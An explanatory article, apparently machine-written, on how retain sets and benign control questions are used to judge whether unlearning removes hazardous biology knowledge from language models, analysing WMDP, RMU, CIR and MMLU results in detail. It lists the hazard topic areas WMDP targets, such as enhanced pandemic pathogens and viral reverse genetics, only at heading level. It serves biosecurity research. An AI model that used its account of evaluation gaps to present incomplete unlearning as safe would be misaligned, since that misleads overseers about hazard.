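# Retain Sets and Matched Benign Controls in Assessments of Hazardous Biology Knowledge in AI Models

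## What are retain sets and benign controls meant to show?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text that include a great deal of biology. Most of this biology is harmless or useful, but a small part could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Researchers therefore test how much of that part a model knows, and some try to remove it without retraining the model from scratch. To show that the removal worked, they usually compare the model's scores before and after the change on two sets of questions, one about hazardous biology and one harmless. If the score on hazardous questions falls and the score on harmless questions stays about the same, they call the removal selective.

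The harmless questions are necessary because a model can score low on hazardous questions for different reasons. It may have lost the dangerous knowledge, as intended, but it may also have lost most of its biology knowledge or its ability to answer questions on any subject.

Altering a model to remove knowledge can break it completely. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked several altered models which pigment makes plants green. One altered by gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted texts, produced a string of punctuation marks, while one altered by a different method named chlorophyll. A multiple-choice test can completely hide this difference. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) ignored what the model would write and counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rated most probable as its answer. A model that can write only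 punctuation still has a most probable letter, so it scores about 25%, as does a model that has lost only the dangerous material.

### Unlearning, and two meanings of "retain set"

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the idea to privacy law. Someone might ask a company to delete their data after the company has already trained a model on it. Retraining the model without the data would solve this, but it is far too expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them).

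Unlearning for privacy at least has a clear standard of success. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits the training data into a forget subset and everything else. Unlearning is exact if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained on everything else alone. This standard is hard to apply to hazardous biology. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or a capability may come from training records that nobody can identify. Nobody can list the documents from which a model learned virology, so nobody can say exactly what a model trained without them would be like.

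Researchers work with stand-ins instead. The *forget set* is a collection of texts or questions that stands for the knowledge they want gone. The *retain set* is a collection of texts that holds the model's other knowledge in place while the change is under way. Most methods then adjust the model to make a weighted sum as small as possible:

total loss = (forget weight × forget loss) + (retain weight × retain loss)

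The forget loss is low when the model has moved away from its earlier knowledge of the forget set, and the retain loss is low when the model still handles the retain set as it did before. Without the retain loss, nothing in the procedure would prevent training from lowering the forget loss by damaging the model's abilities in general.

The literature uses "retain set" for both training examples and test questions. *CURaTE* (2026) uses it in the training sense, for examples that limit the effects of unlearning while it is under way. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) gives the name "retained set" to MMLU, a general knowledge exam scored after unlearning. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, also call MMLU the retain set. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) keeps the two roles separate, using Wikidata, a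 public database of facts, to steady the model during unlearning and MMLU to check for side effects afterwards. A clearer name for the exam questions is *benign controls*, which leaves "retain set" for the training text.

A benign control has to consist of questions that played no part in the training, because a model can do well on questions it practised while losing related knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a non-biological topic, the Challenger space shuttle disaster, using an earlier benchmark that checks retention on the same questions it uses in training. After unlearning with a method called negative preference optimisation, a small Llama model scored 76.5% on those questions, compared with 27.7% for the unaltered model. On fresh questions about topics similarly close to the disaster, it scored 20.8%, compared with 36.0%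 for the unaltered model.

### What WMDP-Bio contains

A public test made of truly dangerous questions would help people misuse biology, so the hazard side of the comparison usually uses *hazard-proxy items*. These are questions whose answers are safe to publish, but knowing the answers correlates with having dangerous knowledge.

Li and colleagues built the best-known set of such items, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions by the count in *ICCU* (2026). (An earlier release had 4,157 questions in all, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary by the non-profit that convened the project, so the oldest published scores do not line up exactly with later ones.)

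To choose the topics, Li and colleagues sketched how someone might develop a biological weapon, from the first idea through cycles of design, building and testing. They then picked areas of dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and hostile uses, that bear on those steps. There are six:

- the history of biological weapons and bioterrorism
- research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, that is, on making existing pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease
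- viral vectors, the engineered viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy
- viral reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses in the laboratory
- knowledge that widens access to pathogens
- laboratory assays that measure the properties of viruses

Academics and technical consultants in biosecurity wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Two further specialists judged whether each biology question gave away sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. The questions deliberately lean towards offensive knowledge because the authors did not want people to use the benchmark to remove knowledge such as biosafety procedures from models.

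The selection is based on a division of biology into three levels, labelled green, yellow and red. Green is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. Yellow is expert-level material that is a precursor, neighbour or component of something dangerous, such as reverse genetics. WMDP-Bio tests this level, and unlearning aims to remove it. Red is knowledge of weapons themselves. WMDP-Bio contains no questions on red knowledge, but the hope is that a model without yellow knowledge will be unable to provide it.

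The evidence for that last step comes from 122 biology questions that experts set aside during the review as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues used them as a private test for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one unlearning method, and a score on 122 questions has a standard error of four or five percentage points. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, so some resemblance was likely.

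Li and colleagues think that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They do not call a high-scoring model unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. High scores are now common. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that human experts score about 60% and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, about 87%.

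The colour scheme also determines in advance what counts as damage. Yellow knowledge has legitimate uses. Viral vectors, for example, are used in medicine, so the authors suggest that approved researchers could have access to the unaltered model. Yet the comparison counts the loss of yellow knowledge as success. Benign controls can therefore come only from the green level, and someone has to decide which knowledge belongs there.

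### The two-by-two comparison

With hazard-proxy items on one side and benign controls on the other, an unlearning experiment yields four numbers: the hazard score before and after (H₀ and H₁) and the control score before and after (C₀ and C₁). The simplest summary is the *difference in differences*, a device familiar from economics and medicine:

(H₀ − H₁) − (C₀ − C₁)

The two scores can be compared by subtracting the fall in the control score from the fall in the hazard score. A large positive result means the hazard score fell much further than the control score. A result near zero means either that both fell by about the same amount or that neither fell.

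Raw percentages have a flaw, however, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. With *g* as the chance of a lucky guess, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, and so *k* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*). Dividing *k* after unlearning by *k* before gives the *chance-corrected retention*, in which the factor (1 − *g*) cancels:

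(after − chance) / (before − chance)

This ratio is the share of the model's above-guessing score that remains. The assumption behind it is crude, since models often have partial knowledge that lets them rule out one or two options. The ratio is also useless if the original model scored barely above chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. For a model that starts well above 25%, it is still the fairer way to compare two tests.

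An example with invented numbers shows what the control adds. A team alters one model in two different ways and scores each version on multiple-choice questions with four options.

| | Hazard before → after | Control before → after | Difference in differences | Hazard retention | Control retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 65 → 35 | 70 → 37 | −3 | 25% | 27% |
| Version B | 65 → 45 | 70 → 68 | 18 | 50% | 96% |

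On the hazard score alone, version A is clearly the better result: it has lost three quarters of its above-guessing score, and version B only half. The control column reverses this. Version A has lost harmless biology in the same proportion, so its low hazard score is no sign that the method found the dangerous part. Version B kept nearly all its harmless biology while its hazard score dropped, and only version B shows any selectivity. (It also still has half of the hazardous knowledge, so nobody should call it safe.)

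The difference in differences and the retention percentage can disagree. Suppose the team had given version A a harder control test, on which the original model scored 45% and version A scored 30%. The control score falls by 15 points and the hazard score by 30, so the difference in differences is 15 points, which looks selective. But control retention is (30 − 25) / (45 − 25), or 25%, the same as for the hazard items. The apparent selectivity comes entirely from the control's lower starting score, which is one reason a control's difficulty matters.

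### MMLU, and controls near and far

Most experiments on WMDP take their benign control from MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) and assembled from practice exams and other free sources. MMLU has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. About 14,000 of the questions are in the test set, with at least 100 per subject. The high school biology questions cover topics such as natural selection, heredity and the cell cycle, and a separate virology subject covers epidemiology and several families of viruses. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts in each field would reach about 90%.

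In some ways, MMLU is a good benign control. It has the same format and 25% floor as WMDP-Bio, and no unlearning method is meant to lower it, so a fall is a sign of *collateral loss*, meaning harm to harmless knowledge or skill. When Li and colleagues applied an older method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, to Zephyr-7B, its WMDP-Bio score fell from 63.7% to 50.2% and its MMLU score from 58.1% to 40.7%. With both scores corrected for chance, the model kept about 65% of its WMDP-Bio score and only 47% of its MMLU score, so the method did more harm to ordinary knowledge than to its target. The WMDP-Bio score alone would have suggested modest progress.

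MMLU has known weaknesses. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in a non-negligible share of the questions and answers. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models and concluded that the total score mostly reflects how well a model retrieves facts. This is partly an advantage for a control, since WMDP-Bio also largely tests knowledge, but it makes a steady MMLU score weaker evidence about reasoning. MMLU is also too easy for the strongest models. Several score above 90%, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). A model with such a high score could presumably lose a fair amount of shaky knowledge and still answer most of the questions correctly. This matters less for the small open models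 common in unlearning research, which start well below that level.

The more serious problem is breadth. MMLU is a *general control*, meaning that it covers many subjects, most of them unrelated to biology. A subject with 150 questions makes up about 1% of the test. If a model's accuracy in that subject fell by 30 points, to the level of guessing, its total score would drop by about a third of a point, which few readers would notice. Diamant and colleagues object to the standard WMDP procedure for this reason, arguing that a model could lose most of its safe microbiology knowledge and its overall MMLU score would barely move.

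It helps somewhat to look at single MMLU subjects, as Li and colleagues did for college biology and virology. But a score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to five points, so a small dip may be noise. College biology is also a broad field, far from the expert virology in the forget set. An *adjacent control* instead uses questions from the specialism closest to the hazardous topic, such as safe virology at expert level. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 such questions for biology, which they call boundary questions.

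General and adjacent controls rule out different explanations of a low hazard score. If a model's overall MMLU score holds steady, it can still answer questions, and if its introductory biology score does too, it has kept its general knowledge of the field. Only an adjacent control can show whether a virologist could still use the model for ordinary work. The difference between general and adjacent is one of degree, and *RippleBench* (2025) treats it as a scale, with 352,961 questions at 999 distances from the topics of WMDP-Bio.

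## How does a retain set shape what unlearning removes?

What biology a model loses or keeps depends heavily on the texts in the forget and retain sets. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a good case to study because its forget set is biology but its retain set is general encyclopaedia text. Li and colleagues published RMU together with WMDP, and researchers have compared many later methods with RMU.

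### How RMU changes a model

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. RMU retrains the model so that an early layer produces large, meaningless activations on hazardous text and its usual activations on benign text.

Before training starts, the procedure draws a random direction *u*, a list of non-negative numbers with an overall length of 1. Multiplying *u* by a constant *c* gives a target, which stays fixed throughout training. The procedure also keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. If h_new(t) stands for the activations of the changing model on token *t*, and h_old(t) for those of the frozen copy, the losses are:

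forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over benign tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars and the square stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. The weight α sets how heavily a change on benign text is penalized relative to a lack of progress on hazardous text.

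This damages the model's answers, and experiments by Li and colleagues suggest the reason is that later layers process very large activations from an earlier layer poorly. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* adds a theoretical argument that pushing activations towards a random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

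The direction of steering seems to matter little. The first release of WMDP used a method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. When Li and colleagues analyzed CUT, they found that it worked by making the activations larger and that the novice-like direction contributed nothing. They replaced it with a random direction and got the same performance. A note in the project's code, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, dates the change to 23 April 2024.

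Li and colleagues chose different settings for each of the three models they altered:

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the losses apply | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Length of the target (*c*) | 6.5 | 300 | 300 |
| Weight of the retain loss (α) | 1,200 | 350 | 1,600 |

Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it (layers 5, 6 and 7 in Zephyr-7B). Within those layers it changes only the MLPs, the blocks that researchers believe store most of a model's factual knowledge. Training is short, with tested runs of 150, 300 and 500 batches of text.

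With an α of 1,200, the retain loss heavily penalizes changes to the model's activations on benign text. In Zephyr-7B, the target has a squared length of about 42, so a hazardous token whose activations start out small has a forget loss of about 42. An average squared drift of just 0.035 on the benign text adds as much to the total loss. RMU therefore strongly protects the retain set and any text that the model processes in much the same way.

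### One update in small numbers

An invented example shows how the forget loss can affect text in neither set. Suppose a single table of weights turns an input of three numbers into an activation of two numbers. The first input number stands for features shared by all virology text, the second for features found only in hazardous text, and the third for features of encyclopaedia prose. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 5, so the target is (3, 4).

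A token from a hazardous paper has the input (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the activation (1, 0). Its forget loss is (1 − 3)² + (0 − 4)², or 20. The retain loss is zero because the model is still identical to its frozen copy, so the first update depends only on the forget loss. If the update moves the activation a tenth of the way to the target, the activation becomes (1.2, 0.4) and the forget loss falls to 16.2.

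The unlearning update changes weights that other inputs also pass through. How far an input's activations move depends on its dot product with the hazardous input, which measures how much the two overlap.

| Source of the token | Input | Overlap with hazardous input | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous paper | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.4) |
| Safe virology | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (0.16, 1.32) |
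| Encyclopaedia | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The safe virology token has moved 80% as far as the hazardous one, and the encyclopaedia token has not moved. If the retain set consists of encyclopaedia text, the retain loss is still zero after this step, so the second update corrects nothing and moves the safe virology token further.

Now suppose the retain set contains safe virology instead. Its squared drift, 0.16² + 0.32² = 0.128, enters the loss, and with an α of 10, the second update exactly restores its activation. But that update also acts through the shared feature, so it moves the hazardous activation back by (0.128, 0.256) and undoes 64% of the first update.

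The two aims are compatible in this example because the hazardous input has a feature that safe virology lacks. With enough further steps, training would shift the change onto that feature. A retain set close to the forget set therefore makes unlearning slower and more delicate, but not necessarily impossible. Real texts may separate much less cleanly than these three.

### Why the biology corpus went unused

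Li and colleagues had planned to preserve general biology knowledge by using a retain set of biology papers. They drew both the forget set and the retain set from PubMed, a large database of biomedical literature. The forget set contains the papers on which the WMDP-Bio questions were based. For the retain set, they sampled papers from across general biology, left out everything in the forget set, and used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the hazardous questions.

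They then trained RMU with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of this retain set, because they found that the method worked better when the retain text was clearly different in content from the forget text, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge". They published the biology set for others to try. RMU's retain loss only restores old activations and does not train a model to predict text, so the model probably did not "relearn" hazardous facts from the benign papers. More likely, as in the invented example, restoring activations on benign biology also restores them on hazardous biology.

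Using Wikitext as the retain set predictably leaves safe virology poorly protected, because no term in the total loss rises when the model gets worse at it unless the damage also shows on Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that with Wikitext "RMU cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain". The altered models kept most of their general biology knowledge, but their scores on MMLU's virology questions fell steeply, and Yi-34B's fell below chance.

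The otherwise unused biology set served for one check. On Yi-34B, the size of the activations on hazardous papers rose sharply after about 200 steps of RMU, while on the benign biology papers it stayed close to its original level. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that RMU preserves benign knowledge. That seems fair for general biology, though activations can change direction without changing size. The check is much weaker for virology, because the keyword filter had already removed many of the papers closest to the forget set.

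The same filter would have limited the biology set's usefulness as a retain set, even if RMU had worked well with it. A paper on an ordinary vaccine could easily mention reverse genetics, one of the hazardous topics, and a keyword search cannot distinguish it from a dangerous paper. Protecting safe virology would require a retain set of safe virology selected by someone with the right expertise.

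### Near and distant retain texts

Other researchers have compared retain sets directly, mostly in experiments on making models forget specific people. Contrary to Li and colleagues, *Opt-Out* (2024) argued that a general retain set such as Wikitext may fail to separate a person from related knowledge. For each person to be forgotten, it drew the retain set from ten other people whose Wikipedia pages had links to and from that person's page.

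Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested what "near" should mean. They made Llama models forget facts about ten famous people or about a set of invented authors, using four unlearning methods, and then measured the damage to three kinds of neighbouring question. If the target was the novelist J. K. Rowling, for example, the neighbours were:

- questions about other people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain
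- questions about people linked to her, such as the actor Emma Watson
- questions with the same sentence structure, such as when Nelson Mandela was born

Of the three kinds of question, performance fell most on those with the same structure as the forget set, even after rewording. It fell about equally on the other two. It fell even further on questions that resembled the forget set in both structure and subject.

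Chang and Lee then used each kind of neighbour as the retain set. Training on questions with the same structure best protected other questions of that structure. Its average advantage over the alternatives was 14.7 percentage points with one form of retain loss and 7.35 points with another. On the other two kinds of neighbour, it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

If this finding carried over to biology, a retain set for WMDP would need to match the forget set in form as well as subject. Wikitext differs from PubMed papers in both. There is some reason to doubt that the finding carries over, however. The benign PubMed papers in Li and colleagues' check have the same form as the hazardous ones, yet unlearning hardly changed the size of the activations on them. Chang and Lee's forget set also consisted of short questions, many with similar structures, which probably gives structure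 more influence than it has in long papers. They say that they did not explore hazardous knowledge.

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, compared near and distant retain sets more directly. They made Llama 3.1 8B forget 20 little-known people. The near retain set covered things directly linked to each person, such as a birthplace, and the distant set covered different people in the same profession. The model forgot more with the near set under two of the three unlearning methods, but it kept more of its other knowledge with the distant set under all three. The distant set was also about three times as large (1,144 questions against 364), so its size may explain the better retention. They recommend mixing both kinds, but their evenly mixed set did not improve forgetting and retention overall, so their results give that advice little support.

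One of their results shows that an MMLU score can miss a large loss of retained knowledge. With the gradient difference method and the near retain set, the model's score for retained knowledge fell below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people, from an overall starting level of 0.73, while its MMLU score rose by about 1.3 points.

In other experiments, the choice of retain text made less difference. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced a retain set of close neighbours with general Wikipedia text, and the score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. The amount of general text may matter even less. Ling and colleagues cut their Wikitext retain set from 500 examples to 25, repeating the examples to keep training the same length, and found no steady fall in MMLU scores. Neither result is much help with virology, because the first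 comes from unlearning knowledge about people and the second from a general control.

It may also be possible to protect near and distant material at different times. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) does this for image classifiers. In the first phase, the method removes a category while protecting only unrelated ones, and in the second it repairs the damage to related categories. When the researchers also protected related categories in the first phase, the model forgot less, and its accuracy on the images it should have forgotten rose to 5% on test images and about 7% on training images. This looks like a mild form of the problem that led Li and colleagues to Wikitext. The two-phase approach suggests a remedy they could have tried with their biology set, though image classifiers are very different from language models.

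All of these studies rely on people to decide which texts are near. It is possible to estimate this from the model itself. In Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, the estimate for one small unlearning step is:

change in loss on other texts ≈ step size × (forget gradient · other gradient)

A gradient lists how the loss on some texts would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and the dot stands for the same kind of overlap as in the invented example. The formula applies to gradient ascent, where a step raises the loss on the forget set. If the overlap is positive, the step also raises the loss on the other texts, and if it is close to zero, their loss changes little.

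*GRACE* (2026) uses gradients in this spirit to select both the retain set and the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) works with the model's internal representations of the texts instead, and ranks candidate retain texts by their distance from the forget set:

distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here *h* represents one candidate, μ is the average of the forget set, and Σ describes how the forget texts vary around that average. Dividing by Σ gives less weight to differences in directions where the forget texts vary a lot. This measure picked out retain texts close to the forget set better than two simpler distances did. For hazardous biology, such a ranking could identify which safe papers most need protection, but experts would still have to judge which papers are safe.

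That judgement takes time, and some researchers would rather avoid retain sets altogether. *CURaTE* presents a method that uses no retain examples. It counts 6,594 of them across four ordinary benchmarks and treats collecting them as a source of delay when knowledge must be removed quickly.

### Removing what hazardous and benign text share

A retain set mostly repairs damage that the forget loss has already done. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to prevent that damage instead. They argue that ordinary unlearning mostly disrupts representations shared by hazardous and benign text, because these make up most of what is active in the model when it processes a hazardous sentence.

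In their main illustration, which uses general facts rather than biology, they had a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris. They then compared the resulting weight change with the change that would unlearn other facts. By this measure, the update disrupted the model's knowledge that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as strongly as its target, and more distant knowledge, such as that diamond contains carbon, about 8% as strongly. Unlearning can make "Paris" a less likely answer in many ways, including by damaging the model's grasp of what a capital is.

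For a single block of weights, the update is roughly the incoming activations multiplied by the gradients that flow back from the loss. If both contain many general features, the update will too. Sondej and Yang first tried to block the parts of the update that harmed a third fact, about Italy. When they blocked individual weights, the disruption was still 33% as large as the intended effect. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced that to 5%. But a single row can help represent several things, including some relevant to the target, so they looked for a more selective method.

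Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, is that tool. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the forget set and record the activations entering each MLP and the gradients coming back to it.
2. Find what these records have in common: their average, and then the directions in which they vary most, known as principal components.
3. Subtract the common part from each activation and each gradient.
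4. Multiply what is left to get the weight update, and recompute the common part after every pass through the forget set.

If *a* is an activation, *m* the average scaled to length 1, and p₁, p₂ and so on the principal components, the subtraction is:

a′ = a − (a · m)m

a_pure = a′ − (a′ · p₁)p₁ − (a′ · p₂)p₂ − …

Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and find that any number between 12 and 48 works about equally well.

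In the invented example, this would amount to deleting the shared virology feature from the hazardous input, which changes it from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0, 0.6, 0). Its overlap with safe virology drops from 0.8 to zero, and its overlap with the original hazardous input drops from 1 to 0.36. Each unlearning step therefore removes less of the hazardous knowledge but does not affect safe virology knowledge.

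CIR assumes that common features are irrelevant. This is plausible for isolated facts, since a feature that recurs across hundreds of sentences about different facts is unlikely to be specific to any of them. It is less plausible for broad skills, because CIR would spare a model's ability to plan a virology experiment if that ability consists largely of features common to the whole forget set. Sondej and Yang raise a similar concern about using CIR to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness.

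Sondej and Yang also replaced the forget loss. Their loss reduces the overlap between an MLP's new output and its original output, and stops at zero. An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, reduces the cosine similarity between the two, which a model can do by adding a large random vector to its activations. Sondej and Yang found this more disruptive for the same amount of unlearning. RMU's forget loss directly pushes activations toward a large random vector, so the criticism probably applies to RMU too, although they did not include it among their baselines.

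CIR's retain set is biology text from the web, similar to the text Li and colleagues had to give up. The baselines, which also trained on it, were hard to tune because forgetting and retaining conflicted, and small changes in the settings could determine which one prevailed. In a cybersecurity run with Circuit Breakers, the retain loss abruptly reversed the earlier unlearning. This is good independent evidence for the conflict that Li and colleagues described. CIR was much easier to tune, presumably because its updates leave less shared material for the retain loss to restore.

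The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and a selection of WMDP-Bio questions, with 112 in the final evaluation. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikitext had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither baseline lowered the hazard score by more than one percentage point, so they raised the baselines' limit to 3%. They then retrained each model on other facts from the same category to see whether the knowledge would return. The lasting fall in accuracy was 80 times larger for CIR than for the better baseline.

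The headline claim that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less only restates the ratio between the two stopping limits, 0.1% and 3%. The 80-fold ratio is large mainly because the baseline's lasting fall was at most about one percentage point. CIR's substantial and lasting reduction is more informative, because CIR achieved it within a limit that allowed the baselines to do almost no unlearning.

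The 0.1% was also measured on Wikitext, so it has the same gap in coverage as Li and colleagues' retain set. CIR's design and its biology retain set give some reason to expect that it spares safe virology, but confirming this would require an adjacent control.

### Benign text in the forget set

The forget set can also cause a model to lose benign knowledge. RMU averages its forget loss over every token of a hazardous paper, and a paper on a dangerous virus also contains statistics, descriptions of ordinary cell culture and many common words. The method pushes the model's activations on all of these towards the random target. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues make this objection to unlearning in general in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, and propose applying the forget loss only to a critical subset of the tokens.

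According to Sondej and Yang, the biology and cybersecurity forget sets published with WMDP contain mostly benign text. They give no percentage, but the claim is consistent with Li and colleagues having built the biology set from whole papers. Sondej and Yang instead had GPT-4.1 write short sentences stating only the fact behind each question. Sentences that earlier researchers had generated for the same purpose often added remarks about the need for careful oversight, so a model trained to forget them would also unlearn safety advice. Sondej and Yang report that cutting the unnecessary text greatly reduced how much unlearning disrupted the model. They used only three sentences per question because adding more made the unlearning worse.

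A forget set can also contain hazardous material that the model never knew. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of this using facts about invented authors, which they could teach to a model or withhold. They ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, in one run on facts the model had learned and in another on the same facts plus an equal number it had never seen. The unseen facts hardly changed how much the model forgot. The probability it gave to the correct answers it was meant to lose ended at 0.31 without them and 0.29 with them. On the facts it was meant to keep, the probability ended at 0.66 without them and 0.41 with them. The model had no knowledge of the unseen facts to erase, so their gradients affected its general abilities instead.

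A small open model has surely not learned everything in the specialist papers of the WMDP forget set, so the same thing could happen there. However, RMU does not use gradient ascent, so the damage might not be as large. Sondej and Yang sensibly dropped questions on which their model had scored worse than chance, as a precaution.

A precise forget set is hard to produce at scale. Sondej and Yang covered fewer than 150 biology questions, and they expect that making a model safe in biology would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would have to write or check the texts. The better their work, the more closely the set would resemble a concentrated collection of dangerous knowledge, so publishing it would be a security risk. Sondej and Yang suggest that specialised bodies coordinate the creation and use of such sets.

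## What happens to general biology scores after unlearning?

After RMU, a model can still answer most general biology questions, but it may do no better than guessing on introductory virology. The clearest evidence is an appendix table in the WMDP paper (Li et al., 2024) that breaks down the results by subject. The models are now old, but few later papers give as much detail.

### Scores by subject in 2024

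Li and colleagues made each model forget hazardous cybersecurity as well as hazardous biology, so both removals contribute to the changes in MMLU. Besides RMU, they tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B:

- LLMU builds on gradient ascent.
- SCRUB trains the model to differ from its original self on the forget set and to match it on the retain set.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) weakens the parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

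The table gives each score before and after unlearning, with chance-corrected retention in brackets.

| | WMDP-Bio | All of MMLU | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 (16%) | 58.1 → 57.1 (97%) | 68.1 → 63.2 (89%) | 52.4 → 25.9 (3%) |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 (11%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (96%) | 88.9 → 84.0 (92%) | 57.2 → 22.3 (none) |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 (18%) | 68.2 → 67.1 (97%) | 82.6 → 81.3 (98%) | 50.0 → 34.3 (37%) |
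| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 63.7 → 59.5 (89%) | 58.1 → 44.7 (60%) | 68.1 → 54.2 (68%) | 52.4 → 37.4 (45%) |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 63.7 → 43.8 (49%) | 58.1 → 51.2 (79%) | 68.1 → 53.5 (66%) | 52.4 → 40.3 (56%) |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 63.7 → 50.2 (65%) | 58.1 → 40.7 (47%) | 68.1 → 46.5 (50%) | 52.4 → 38.0 (47%) |

For Zephyr-7B under RMU, the brackets come from these calculations:

WMDP-Bio: (31.2 − 25) / (63.7 − 25) = 6.2 / 38.7 ≈ 16%

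College biology: (63.2 − 25) / (68.1 − 25) = 38.2 / 43.1 ≈ 89%

Virology: (25.9 − 25) / (52.4 − 25) = 0.9 / 27.4 ≈ 3%

Zephyr-7B therefore kept a smaller share of its introductory virology score (3%), which RMU was supposed to spare, than of its score on WMDP-Bio, the hazard proxy (16%). This difference is not reliable, because the 3% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points if the virology test had 166 questions, as its percentages suggest. Yi-34B shows the same pattern more strongly, but Mixtral kept about twice as large a share of its virology score as of its WMDP-Bio score. Averaging the three models' scores before calculating retention gives about 9% for virology and 15% for WMDP-Bio. The safest conclusion is that RMU removed introductory virology about as thoroughly as the knowledge it targeted.

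General biology scores fell much less. College biology dropped by 1.3 to 4.9 points, which is close to what chance could produce on a test of this size, although all three models' scores fell. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which cover knowledge nobody had tried to remove, stayed at 45.8%, so the model had not lost the ability to answer technical questions, or even questions about weapons.

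The virology scores also have a low ceiling. GPT-4 scored 93.9% on college biology but only 58.2% on virology, and the three open models were already close to that virology score before unlearning. Wrong answer keys, which *Are We Done with MMLU?* found to be particularly common in virology, may be partly responsible for GPT-4's low score.

The older methods were worse overall, though not on every measure. LLMU and SSD both lowered virology and college biology scores by a larger proportion than the hazard score they targeted. SCRUB preserved a slightly larger share of the virology score than of the hazard score, so by this measure it was more selective than RMU on the same model. But SCRUB also severely damaged the model's ability to work as a chatbot. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's replies, Zephyr-7B scored 7.33 before unlearning, 7.10 after RMU, 1.43 after SCRUB and 1.00 after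 LLMU. Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB may have done poorly because it needs access to most of the training data it is meant to remove.

### Why the MMLU total barely moved

Zephyr-7B's virology score fell by 26.5 points, but its MMLU total fell by only one. Virology is about 1% of the test, so its collapse took less than a third of a point off the total:

(166 / 14,000) × 26.5 ≈ 0.31 points

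The model answered 87 virology questions correctly before unlearning and 43 after. This drop changes the overall MMLU score by less than the standard error of a single score, which is about 0.4 points. Giving every subject equal weight would make the drop only slightly more visible, since virology is one of 57 subjects and its decline would lower the average by 0.46 points.

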